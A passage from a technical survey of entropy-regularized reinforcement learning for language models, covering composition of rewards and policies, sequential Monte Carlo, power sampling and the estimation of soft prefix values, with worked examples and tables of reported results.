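Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended the correction from weighted averages to any function of the rewards. They treat the difference between a new reward and an old one as a task of its own, with the old optimal policy as the reference. For text, their theorem reduces to

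Z_new(s) = Z_old(s) · E_old[ exp( (r_new − r_old)/β ) | s ]

where the average is over continuations from the model that is optimal for the old reward. In the earlier two-token example with opposed models and β = 1, the average after A is 0.9 × 3/9 + 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.6, the same overlap that the two models' probabilities gave. This route needs only one model, but it needs both rewards.

Summed values can be too high even without a KL penalty. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) prove that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal Q-function for a non-negative weighted sum of rewards is at most the same weighted sum of the optimal Q-functions for the separate rewards. They use upper and lower bounds of this kind to clip the values an agent learns, and report that clipping makes learning more efficient.

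### Why summing worked on a robot

Haarnoja and colleagues had more success with uncorrected values. In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position, and separately to a given vertical position. They averaged the two Q-functions and trained a sampler for the average on data they already had. The next table gives the final distance from the combined goal, compared with that of a policy trained directly on that goal. DDPG and NAF are older methods; DDPG learns a single action for each state, and NAF learns a normal distribution around one.

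| Goal | Soft Q-learning, direct | Soft Q-learning, averaged | DDPG, direct | DDPG, averaged | NAF, direct | NAF, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

For soft Q-learning, the averaged policies did about as well as the direct ones. The differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't show that averaging is better.

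Haarnoja and colleagues tested a combination of two policies on a real Sawyer arm, one for stacking Lego blocks and one for avoiding an obstacle. Each policy and the combination ran ten trials with the obstacle present. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, and the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75 percent, and the trials measured task success, not distance from the optimal soft values.

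Summing worked because these goals were compatible. A policy rewarded only for horizontal position spreads its behavior over all vertical positions, including the one the other policy is rewarded for reaching. The avoidance policy was also rewarded for moving toward the target block, so both robot policies favored many of the same movements. In the tricky tasks, however, the actions that both policies favored led to a state where the policies then favored different actions.

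Haarnoja and colleagues' bound on the loss from acting on averaged Q-values is loose. It sums a worst-case divergence penalty over the actions of the combined policy. In the two-token example with opposed models, the bound is 5/9 × 0.511 = 0.284, while the actual loss is 0.032. This calculation includes the factor of one half that appears in the proof but not in the theorem's statement. The bound is nearly nine times too large because it does not account for the disagreement that also affects the optimum.

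The gap between the theorem's bound and the actual loss can grow with length. In the earlier example of a 500-token response with a token normalizer of 0.99 at every prefix, the token-level product is exact, but the bound on its loss exceeds 1,200β because the disagreement at each token is added once for every earlier token. A large bound of this kind is therefore not evidence that the product performs badly.

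### Tiny language models with exact normalizers

Blondel and colleagues ran their tests on sequences of length 4 from a vocabulary of 8 tokens, which gives 4,096 possible sequences, and on sequences of length 8 from a vocabulary of 4 tokens, which gives 65,536. They could therefore compute every normalizing constant and every training loss exactly by enumerating all the sequences.

In each setting, two transformers were trained to match an invented target distribution. One gave each whole sequence a single score, and the other predicted each token from the tokens before it. The networks had either 3,633 or 76,609 parameters, and the smaller ones had fewer parameters than there were sequences.

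Both kinds of network reached the same minimum loss, as the bijection between rewards and logits predicts for models that can fit any table. Their losses also stayed close throughout training, which the bijection doesn't predict. At this scale, learning to account for future tokens from the prefix alone was no harder than scoring finished sequences. These results are weak evidence about long text, where training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

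Blondel and colleagues also compared the logits in two ways. They first summed the next-token logits along each sequence and compared the totals with the whole-sequence scores. The totals and scores need not agree, because each logit includes the soft value of what follows. They then converted the whole-sequence scores into next-token logits by the soft Bellman recursion and compared these with the trained logits at each prefix, after removing arbitrary constants. When the target spread its probability over many sequences, the two sets of logits converged.

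When the target put nearly all its probability on one sequence, the KL divergence still went to zero but the largest difference between logits did not. A token with a logit 20 below the best has a probability of about two in a billion. Lowering that logit by another 20 hardly changes the distribution, but it would change the token's soft advantage by 20β. A model can therefore generate almost perfect samples while its log-ratios are badly wrong for tokens it almost never chooses.

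### Applying the error bound to the token-level product

Blondel and colleagues also measured the KL divergence, and it stayed below their bound of 2Tε, where ε is the largest logit error and T is the maximum length in tokens. Since each logit is off by at most ε, the log of the softmax denominator is too, so each token's log-probability is off by at most 2ε. Summing the expected errors over at most T tokens gives the bound.

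A short deduction extends the bound to products of models, which Blondel and colleagues don't consider. The token-level product omits the factor exp(−C(sa)/β), so its logits are off by C(sa)/β. Shifting every logit at s by the same constant doesn't change the token probabilities, so we can center the errors around zero. The largest error is then R(s)/(2β), where R(s) is the largest difference in C(sa) between two available tokens. The KL divergence of the product from the optimum is therefore at most T times the largest R(s)/β.

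This limit is far too loose for small errors. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, gives a second limit of (R(s)/β)²/8 per token. The table shows both limits for the two-token example with opposed models. Only the first token contributes, because the product makes no error on the last one.

| β | R/β | Actual KL divergence | Linear limit | Quadratic limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
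| 1 | 0.51 | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.267 | 1.52 | 0.287 |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 2.93 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

The quadratic limit is nearly exact at moderate β, but the linear limit is tighter once R/β exceeds 8. The difference matters most for long responses. When logits are within 0.01 of their exact values over 500 tokens, the quadratic limit lowers the bound from 10 to 0.025, so small logit errors have less effect than Blondel and colleagues' bound suggests.

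Exactly solvable problems confirm the identities and show that summed values err on the optimistic side, but they can't be used to determine R for a large model. If R/β were 0.1 at every prefix of a 500-token response, the product's KL divergence from the optimum would be at most 0.63. If it were 1, the limit would be 62.5, which rules out almost nothing. R depends on how much the choice of next token changes the disagreement between two trained models over everything they might write afterward, which can't be learned from a grid of 64 squares or a list of 4,096 sequences.

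## Experiments that multiply or sharpen language models

A prefix has too many possible continuations to list with a large language model, so researchers have to judge the effect of the missing correction indirectly. They can test whether responses improve when the token-level product is replaced by samplers that come closer to the sequence-level product. A similar comparison is possible with a single model, because raising its next-token probabilities to a power also leaves out a term that depends on all possible continuations.

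### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues proposed multi-objective decoding (MOD) in 2024. MOD is a greedy decoding rule, but its optimality theorem is about complete responses. The theorem replaces the KL-penalized objective with the problem of finding the response that the reference model makes most likely among all responses whose combined reward reaches some threshold. For models trained with a KL penalty, it states that for some threshold the solution is the response with the highest value of Π_i π_i(y|x)^{w_i}.

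The KL case has a short proof. The product is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp( r_w(y)/β ). Let y* be the response that maximizes it, and set the threshold to r_w(y*). Any other response that reaches the threshold has a reward factor at least as large as that of y*, so if it had a higher reference probability, its product would be larger, which contradicts the choice of y*. The proof doesn't need the normalizer, because dividing every response's score by the same constant doesn't change which one is highest. The user doesn't choose the threshold, which depends on the prompt, the weights and β.

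The theorem doesn't cover the step from complete responses to single tokens, which Shi and colleagues say improves efficiency "without much performance loss". In the two-token example with opposed models and β = 1, the best complete responses begin with B and have a combined reward of 1.39. A greedy decoder starts with A, because the product gives A a probability of 5/9, and ends with a combined reward of 1.10.

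Greedy decoding can miss the best response even with a single model, since an opening may be likely only because many mediocre responses begin with it. MOD's errors could therefore come from the greedy search, the missing divergence correction, or both.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one model per reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, the rewards were quality and faithfulness, and they tried eleven weightings of the two. They compared MOD with "rewarded soups", which averages the models' parameters, and with retraining a model on each weighted reward. MOD generally gave better trade-offs than either. For a general assistant, the rewards were helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. MOD beat parameter averaging on every pair of rewards, and by 12.8 percent overall when all three had equal weight. It did worse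 than retraining when balancing harmlessness and humor.

These results don't isolate the effect of the missing correction. Parameter averaging isn't an approximation to the sequence-level product, so the 12.8 percent only shows that multiplying probabilities worked better than averaging parameters. Retraining targets the right optimum, but PPO reaches it only approximately, which probably helps explain why MOD could beat it on summaries. The plots also show rewards without the KL penalty, so a method could score higher by moving further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the KL divergence, because MOD doesn't yield a sampling policy, and they present example responses instead. A direct test would sample from both the token-level and sequence-level products, using the same models and weights.

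### Sequential Monte Carlo

Chan and colleagues ran such a test with sequential Monte Carlo, an algorithm that writes several responses in parallel and shifts its effort toward the promising ones. For a product of models, it works as follows:

1. Start M empty responses, called particles, each with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token drawn from the token-level product.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the token normalizer z(s) at the prefix it has just extended.
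4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw M particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and give all the copies the same weight.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every particle is complete.

Step 3 uses the token normalizers because multiplying by them turns the token-level product into the sequence-level product, up to a constant. Chan and colleagues prove that drawing tokens this way minimizes the variance of the weight update. They measure how uneven the weights are by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of particles, M, when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In their experiments, they resample when it drops below 0.9M.

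In the two-token example, suppose nine particles split in exactly the proportions given by the token-level product, with five starting with A and four with B. The normalizer at the prompt is 1, so the first step does not change the weights. At the second step, the weight of each A particle drops to 0.6. The A particles then have a total weight of 3, against 4 for the B particles, which gives A the optimal share of 3/7.

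The algorithm corrects for the models' disagreement after A one token late, because it can measure that disagreement only when it extends A. If the disagreement appears only several hundred tokens after the opening, resampling may already have eliminated every particle with the better opening. The algorithm converges to the sequence-level product as the number of particles grows without limit, but with ten particles the result depends on how soon the disagreement shows up in the normalizers, unless the sampler also has an estimate of each prefix's value.

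As with simple reweighting, the average of the final weights, Ẑ, estimates the models' overlap at the prompt, exp(−C(x)/β).

### Did closer sampling raise accuracy?

Chan and colleagues used three tasks with automatically checkable answers: writing JSON documents that fit a given schema, sorting words alphabetically, and turning questions into SQL queries. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Most ensembles combined one model under two different prompts for the same task. Others combined two models under one prompt and worked on bytes, since the models divide text into different tokens. Each test used 100 problems, five runs and, by default, ten particles. Accuracy was the share of the final weight on correct answers.

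The table compares the two ways of sampling an equally weighted product of two prompts. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Task and model | Better single prompt | Token-level product | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, Phi | 83.5 ± 1.9 | 87.2 ± 4.4 | 86.4 ± 1.0 |
| Word sorting, Phi | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 27.2 ± 5.1 | 27.6 ± 1.2 |
| Word sorting, Llama | 38.6 ± 1.5 | 43.2 ± 6.0 | 40.9 ± 0.7 |
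| SQL, Qwen | 53.6 ± 1.0 | 49.4 ± 2.9 | 50.9 ± 1.1 |
| SQL, Llama | 38.4 ± 1.8 | 43.6 ± 3.4 | 41.7 ± 1.7 |

These comparisons show no gain in accuracy from the correction. The two product columns differ by at most 2.3 points, the intervals overlap in every row, and the uncorrected product is ahead in three of the five rows. However, the intervals for the token-level product are wide, so there could still be a difference of a few points in either direction. Increasing the number of particles from 10 to 25 changed the accuracy of the best ensemble by at most 0.4 points in any of the nine combinations of task and model.

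Chan and colleagues are more optimistic, based on a different analysis. The mean of log Ẑ is at most the logarithm of the true overlap minus the KL divergence of the algorithm's output from its target, so a higher mean lowers the upper bound on that divergence. For each problem, they varied the number of particles and correlated log Ẑ with accuracy. For the product, the average rank correlation was positive in all nine combinations and statistically significant in six, ranging from 0.03 to 0.31 with a mean of about 0.17. Accuracy rose mainly over the first few particles and was stable beyond ten. This is reasonable evidence that sampling closer to the target helps, but the correlations are too weak to suggest that the token-level product loses much accuracy on these tasks.

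The experiments also included ensembles that average the models' probabilities instead of multiplying them. The exact average over complete responses is equivalent to picking one of the two prompts at random, so its accuracy is the mean of theirs. With Llama on word sorting, the prompts scored 38.6 and 36.5, and sequential Monte Carlo gave the mixture 37.4. Averaging at each token scored 41.2 ± 6.5. More accurate sampling can't help here, because the exact average never scores higher than the better prompt. Accordingly, the correlations between log Ẑ and accuracy were close to zero.

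The correction probably matters less on these tasks than it would elsewhere. Two prompts that ask for the same sorted list lead to mostly similar predictions about what should follow each token. In the GPT-2 test with physicists and authors, the prompts asked for different things, and the completions ranked very differently under the two products. Chan and colleagues report that closer sampling also helped on grade-school math problems but not on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The two products are the same when a response is a single letter. They didn't test open-ended writing or dialogue, where the choice of an opening could matter more.

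Sampling more accurately also takes longer. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.76 seconds per response with one prompt and 2.34 seconds with the token-level product. Sequential Monte Carlo took 15 seconds with 10 particles and 104 seconds with 75.

### Mixing models during training

A more recent method uses the token-level product in training as well. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, give one language model several sets of learned prompt vectors, one for each reward, and train each set separately. An additional "negative" set learns to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. Their method, PRISM, aims at the distribution

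π*(y|x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y|x)^{w_k} / π_neg(y|x)^γ, where Σ_k w_k − γ = 1

If every component is optimal for its own reward, this is the optimum over complete responses for the weighted rewards minus γ times the failure score, because the exponents sum to one.

To sample from it, Liang and colleagues add the components' logits at each token, with the same weights, and apply the softmax. They justify this by stating that the log normalizing constants combine into one constant that doesn't depend on the token. This is true of the prompt partition functions but not of the prefix partition functions Z_k(sa), which depend on the token a. PRISM therefore samples from a token-level product without the correction. One exponent is negative, so the error can have either sign, as in proxy tuning.

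Training may compensate for some of this error, because the components train on responses that the uncorrected mixture generates. The mixture also becomes the reference model for the next round.

On two sets of science questions, PRISM scored 62.7 overall with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, compared with 45.0 for the best method that combined the rewards before training. Most of that lead came from following the required format. On the harder set, GPQA, PRISM's responses had the right format 81 percent of the time, against at most 28 percent for the other methods, but its answers were right 33 percent of the time, against at most 31 percent. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the overall lead was only 0.6 points. The reported lead of 8.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen seems to include an arithmetic error, because PRISM's three GPQA scores average 47.6, not the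 reported 58.45. Correcting the average would reduce the lead to about 2.6 points. These experiments compare training methods, so they don't measure how much omitting the correction hurts performance.

### Sharpening a single model

Developers often sample at a low temperature, dividing the logits by a number τ below one before applying the softmax. This is the same as raising each next-token probability to the power α = 1/τ and renormalizing, which makes likely tokens more likely. Power sampling instead applies the exponent to complete responses, so a response y has probability proportional to p(y)^α. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) describe the belief that the two methods are equivalent as a common misconception.

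The power distribution is a KL-regularized optimum. Take the model p as its own reference, set β = 1, and let the reward be (α − 1) log p(y). The closed form gives

π*(y) ∝ p(y) exp( (α − 1) log p(y) ) = p(y)^α

The reward here is high for text that the model already makes likely. All probabilities are conditional on the prompt, which the notation omits. Writing p(s) for the probability that a response begins with the prefix s, the prefix partition function is

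Z(s) = Σ_z p(z|s) p(sz)^{α−1} = p(s)^{α−1} Σ_z p(z|s)^α

Substituting this into π*(a|s) = p(a|s) Z(sa)/Z(s) gives the exact next-token rule:

π*(a|s) = p(a|s)^α · Σ_z p(z|sa)^α / Σ_z p(z|s)^α

Unlike the denominator, which is the same for every token, the sum over continuations of sa depends on the token a, and low-temperature sampling leaves it out. For α = 2, this sum is the probability that two independent continuations of sa match word for word.

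The sum is also a function of the Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H_α(s) = log( Σ_z p(z|s)^α ) / (1 − α)

The missing factor for token a is therefore exp( −(α − 1) H_α(sa) ). If the reward for each token is (α − 1) log p(a|s), then the soft value of a prefix is −(α − 1) H_α(s). The exact rule favors tokens after which the rest of the text is more predictable. Low-temperature sampling is exact at a prefix only if the remaining entropy H_α(sa) is the same after every available token, just as the token-level product is exact only if C(sa) is the same after every token.

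Karan and Du illustrate the difference between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution with two-token responses. Their probabilities sum to 0.90, so they are rescaled here. The response ab has probability 4/9, and ba and bb have probability 5/18 each. The first token is therefore a with probability 4/9, or 44 percent. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights a by (4/9)² and b by (5/9)², which lowers the probability of a to 39 percent. The power distribution halves the weight of b, because two independent continuations of b match half the time, and this raises the probability of a to 56 percent.

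The effect grows with the number of continuations. Suppose one token has a single continuation and another has N equally likely ones. The exact rule favors the first token unless the second is more than N^{1−1/α} times as likely. With α = 4 and N = 1,000, that factor is 178. Karan and Du argue that this bias suits reasoning, where a plausible but wrong token can leave the model with only continuations that are individually unlikely.

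### What power sampling gains

Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change and decides at random whether to keep it. Their sampler writes the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts the new version with probability

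min( 1, p(y′)^α q(y|y′) / ( p(y)^α q(y′|y) ) )

Here y is the current text, y′ is the proposed text, and q is the probability of proposing one from the other. The normalizer of p^α cancels in the ratio. For reasoning tasks, the sampler drew its proposals from the model at temperature 1/α and made ten attempts per block. With these proposals, the ratio depends only on the token normalizers, Σ_b p(b|s)^α, along the old and new versions of the rewritten part, so the sampler tends to accept a rewrite if the model's next-token distributions are more concentrated along it than along the old version. Producing a 679-token response, the average length on the math benchmark, requires generating nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

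The method was tested with α = 4 on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA. The comparison was with the same models trained on math problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one response per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
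| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
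| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Without any training, power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen models and beats it on programming with all three models. Its largest lead over GRPO is 59.8 points, for Phi on HumanEval, but much of that lead is due to GRPO training making Phi worse at programming.

Comparing power sampling with low temperature is the best way to estimate the effect of the missing factor. Averaged over the nine rows, power sampling gains 20.7 points over ordinary sampling, while low temperature alone gains 14.1. The remaining 6.6 points are the best available estimate of what looking beyond the next token adds. Some of the individual differences are small. The version of GPQA used has 198 questions, so the 1.5-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to three questions. But power sampling beats low temperature in all nine rows, which would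 be unlikely if looking ahead had no effect.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges general helpfulness, power sampling's advantage is less consistent. It beat low-temperature sampling with both Qwen models but scored slightly lower with Phi (17.65 versus 18.15).

Power sampling also preserves variety. If a problem counts as solved when any of several responses is right, GRPO's success rate levels off as the number of responses grows, while power sampling's keeps rising and eventually matches that of ordinary sampling from the base model.

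### Missing the target or choosing the wrong one

Better scores don't show that the sampler produces the power distribution. Metropolis–Hastings guarantees the right distribution only after enough steps, and the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* (2026) finds that samplers don't produce the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation.

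Some of Karan and Du's observations are consistent with that finding. Their AlpacaEval scores improved when they drew proposals at temperature 0.5. A sampler that had reached its target would give the same results whichever proposals it used, because the proposals affect only how fast it gets there. They also found that accuracy on MATH500 rose by 3 to 4 points between zero and two rewriting attempts per block, rose by at most that much again between two and ten, and then stayed roughly constant. This plateau could mean either that the sampler converged or that it got stuck.

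The opening of a response is especially hard for the sampler to revise. Of ten random positions in a 679-token response, fewer than one on average falls in the first 50 tokens. A proposal that changes the opening also has to rewrite everything after it, so hundreds of new tokens are compared with text the sampler has already improved. The exact rule differs from low-temperature sampling mainly because it accounts for what follows each token. Revision therefore matters most for early choices, such as which of two approaches to a problem to take, but those are the choices the sampler is least able to revise.

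Even a perfect sampler might not give better answers. The reward (α − 1) log p(y) depends on how likely a particular wording is, whereas correctness depends only on the final answer, which many wordings can share. Suppose a model begins a careful solution with probability 0.6 and a hasty one with probability 0.4. The careful opening leads to six equally likely wordings, all with the right answer, and the hasty one leads to a single wording with a wrong answer. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses the careful opening 84 percent of the time. Under the exact power distribution, the six careful wordings have a total weight of 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006, and the hasty one has a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, so the answer is right only 2 percent of the time. The factor that helped in Karan and Du's two-token example does harm here because the right answer's probability is divided among many wordings.

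A similar problem arises with length. Any particular long response is usually less likely than a short one, because more of its tokens could have been different. Suppose the ordinary responses to a prompt have a Rényi entropy of 60, or 0.1 per token over 600 tokens. At α = 4, their combined weight is about exp(−180). An empty response has a weight equal to the fourth power of the model's probability of stopping immediately, which is larger if that probability exceeds exp(−45), or about 3 in 10^20. The exact power distribution would then consist mostly of empty responses. Karan and Du's sampler would almost never find them, because its low-temperature proposals make a rare early stop even rarer. Its responses on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary responses. If real models stop early with even roughly that probability, the sampler works partly because it does not reach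 its target distribution.

Accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 and changed little for other values above 2. If more likely responses were always better and the sampler followed its target accurately, accuracy would keep rising with α. Karan and Du caution that maximizing likelihood isn't necessarily best for reasoning. But because the sampler is approximate, the plateau might come from the target distribution itself or from the sampler's failure to follow it.

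An experiment could tell these explanations apart by running samplers with different proposals until their outputs agreed, then measuring accuracy. If accuracy rose as the samplers converged, more efficient samplers would be worth building. If it fell, the reward would need to change, for example by scoring the probability of the final answer instead of that of one wording.

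## Experiments that estimate the value of a prefix

Sequential Monte Carlo and Metropolis–Hastings can correct a bad opening only after the sampler has generated the text that follows it. With V(s), a sampler could give each opening the right probability from the start. Nobody can compute V(s) exactly for a large model, but several methods estimate it.

### Averaging sampled continuations

Z(s) is an average over the reference model's continuations, so the simplest method is to sample N of them, z_1 to z_N, and compute

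V̂(s) = β log( (1/N) Σ_i exp( r(sz_i)/β ) )

The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of Z(s), but Zhang proves that V̂(s) is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so underestimating Z(s) by some amount lowers the logarithm more than overestimating Z(s) by the same amount raises it.

In the two-token example with β = 1, exp(r) after the token A is 9 or 1 with equal probability, and V(A) is 1.609. The average of exp(r) over two sampled continuations is 9 with probability 1/4, 5 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. The logarithms of these averages are 2.197, 1.609 and 0, so the expected value of the estimate V̂(A) is 1.354, which is below V(A). With a single continuation, V̂(A) is that continuation's reward, so its expected value is the mean reward.

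V̂(s) is instead too high on average if one of the N continuations comes from the optimal model and the rest come from the reference model. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes this method and extends it to sequential Monte Carlo. The table shows both estimates for the example.

| Continuations | Mean of V̂(A), all from the reference model | Mean of V̂(A), one from the optimal model |
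|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.099 | 1.978 |
| 2 | 1.354 | 1.793 |
| 4 | 1.502 | 1.697 |

The two columns approach 1.609 from opposite sides, so the gap between them limits the estimate's average error. This method needs an exact sample from the optimal model, which is hard to get. Zhao and colleagues used rejection sampling, which could take hundreds of thousands of attempts in one of their tasks.

Reducing β makes the bias much worse. In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the reward is 0 for success and −1 for failure, and β = 0.1. The true value is −0.46. Eight samples contain no success 92 percent of the time, which gives V̂ = −1, and exactly one success 7 percent of the time, which gives V̂ = −0.21. The mean of V̂ is −0.94, and no possible outcome is close to the true value. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), which uses this estimate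 in training, notes that the estimate approaches the highest sampled reward as β goes to zero. It can't exceed that reward for any β, so it is of little use when good continuations are too rare to appear in the sample.

With 800 samples of the same problem, the standard error of V̂ falls to about 0.035. The number of samples needed depends mainly on the success rate, and usually has to be several times the inverse of that rate.

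### Prompt values as training targets

Two methods estimate the soft value only at the prompt and leave the later prefixes to training. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, sample eight responses per prompt from the reference model before training begins. Their algorithm, A\*-PO, then generates one response per prompt at a time and reduces the squared error

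( β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − ( r(y) − V̂(x) ) )²

If V̂(x) is exact, the optimal model makes this error zero for every response. On competition mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B, training took 11.0 hours with A\*-PO, 20.2 with GRPO and 20.5 with PPO. The model trained with A\*-PO solved 76.2 percent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 73.2 percent for GRPO and 74.4 percent for PPO, and had a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was about the same for all three methods.

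These results provide little evidence about whether eight samples give an accurate soft value. Brantley and colleagues set β to 1/2 in the estimate to make it smoother, but to 0.001 in the training loss. For a problem that the reference model solves half the time, with rewards of 0 and 1, V(x) is 0.72 at β = 1/2 and 0.999 at β = 0.001. So even a perfect estimate at β = 1/2 would be the wrong target for the loss. The training probably works anyway because at β = 0.001 a log-ratio of 100 contributes only 0.1 to the error. The update is then close to an ordinary policy gradient with V̂(x) as its baseline, and changing a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

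Cohen and colleagues took more care over the estimate in Soft Policy Optimization (SPO), with 800 samples per prompt and the same β, about 1/11.5, throughout. Their training target is

V̂(x) + β Σ_t log( π_θ(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t) ) ≈ r(y)

For a programming problem that the reference model solves 1 percent of the time, V(x) is about −0.40. A correct program's log-ratios must sum to 4.6, which makes the program 100 times as likely as under the reference model. An incorrect program's must sum to −6.9, which makes it one-thousandth as likely. If the estimate V̂(x) is wrong, no model can meet the target for every response, because the required probabilities would not sum to one. When the success rate is one in 10,000, 800 samples usually contain no correct program, and V̂(x) is then −1 instead of the true −0.79.

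SPO has no separate loss for intermediate prefixes, because partial sums of log-ratios satisfy the soft Bellman equation whatever the model's weights are. It can also learn from responses written by any model or person. Cohen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on competitive programming problems and evaluated it on the CodeContests and TACO benchmarks. In one run, half the training data came from earlier runs, a 70-billion-parameter model and human solutions. The share of problems with at least one correct program in ten attempts rose steadily under SPO and declined somewhat under PPO. With a single attempt, PPO did better, at 8.4 percent compared with 6.3 for SPO with mixed data and 6.0 without. SPO was faster because the machines generating responses didn't need the newest weights after every batch.

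One of their ablations tested whether prefix values are worth estimating. They searched correct programs for "pivotal" tokens, where the reference model's chance of success changes sharply, and ran ten continuations at each token the search visited. Training on the resulting value estimates clearly improved performance, although the estimates covered only 50,000 programs. Training on the same continuations, treated as ordinary complete responses, didn't help. The gain therefore came from averaging the outcomes into a value for the prefix, not from the extra text. Ten continuations give only a crude estimate of the success rate, but they are enough to detect a large change in it.

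Cohen and colleagues also point out that the bias from taking the logarithm can be avoided by training a network with cross-entropy to predict Z(s) as a probability of "success". This loss is linear in the target, so an unbiased estimate of Z(s) gives an unbiased estimate of the loss.

### Learned values that guide a frozen model

Sampling continuations at every step of decoding would take a lot of compute. A decoder that compared ten candidate tokens at each of 500 positions, using eight continuations per candidate, would generate about ten million tokens to write one response. A network trained in advance can instead predict the value of each candidate in one pass.

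Zhao and colleagues call such a prediction a twist function, a term from statistics. The optimal twist for a prefix is Z(s), up to a constant shared by all prefixes of the same length. The sampler multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by the twists of the resulting prefixes and renormalizes. This next-token rule is optimal when the twists are exact. Sequential Monte Carlo can use its weights to correct the error from approximate twists.

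Contrastive twist learning trains the twists by minimizing, separately at each prefix length, the KL divergence of the target distribution over prefixes from the twisted one. Each update raises the twist on prefixes of responses drawn from the target and lowers it on prefixes that the current twists make likely. Exact samples from the target are often unavailable, so the method can use weighted samples from its current sampler instead.

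The tasks were small enough to measure how far each sampler was from the target distribution, which is rare in this literature. One task was to generate toxic stories with a model trained on children's stories, and the other was to generate one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium. In both, a text's target probability was proportional to its probability under the base model times a classifier's probability that it had the required property. The table gives KL divergences between the sampler and the target in both directions. The methods in the first four rows use twists to guide the base model, without resampling, and those in the last two train a new model.

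| Method | Toxic stories, sampler from target | Toxic stories, target from sampler | Reviews, sampler from target | Reviews, target from sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
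| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

The sampler's score falls below V(x) by exactly β times the first KL divergence. On both tasks, contrastive twists were the best of the four ways to learn a value. FUDGE, the weakest on toxic stories, trains a classifier on the base model's continuations, which are seldom toxic. Soft Q-learning penalizes violations of the soft Bellman recursion, and its results show that enforcing this equation, though it is correct, doesn't guarantee the best approximation.

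Contrastive learning did worse on an infilling task, in which the model had to write 15 tokens leading to a given 10-token ending. Its divergence from the target was 23.9, against 13.3 for the distributional policy gradient. In a stricter version of the toxicity task, drawing up to 2,048 samples from the base model generally produced no qualifying stories. Resampling with the learned twists eventually produced enough qualifying stories, and using the twists to choose each token required far fewer samples than resampling did.

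The other learned methods work with larger models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, train a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards that the reference model would obtain from a prefix. The soft value for any β then follows from a formula, without retraining. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the distribution is a single number, the success probability p(s), and

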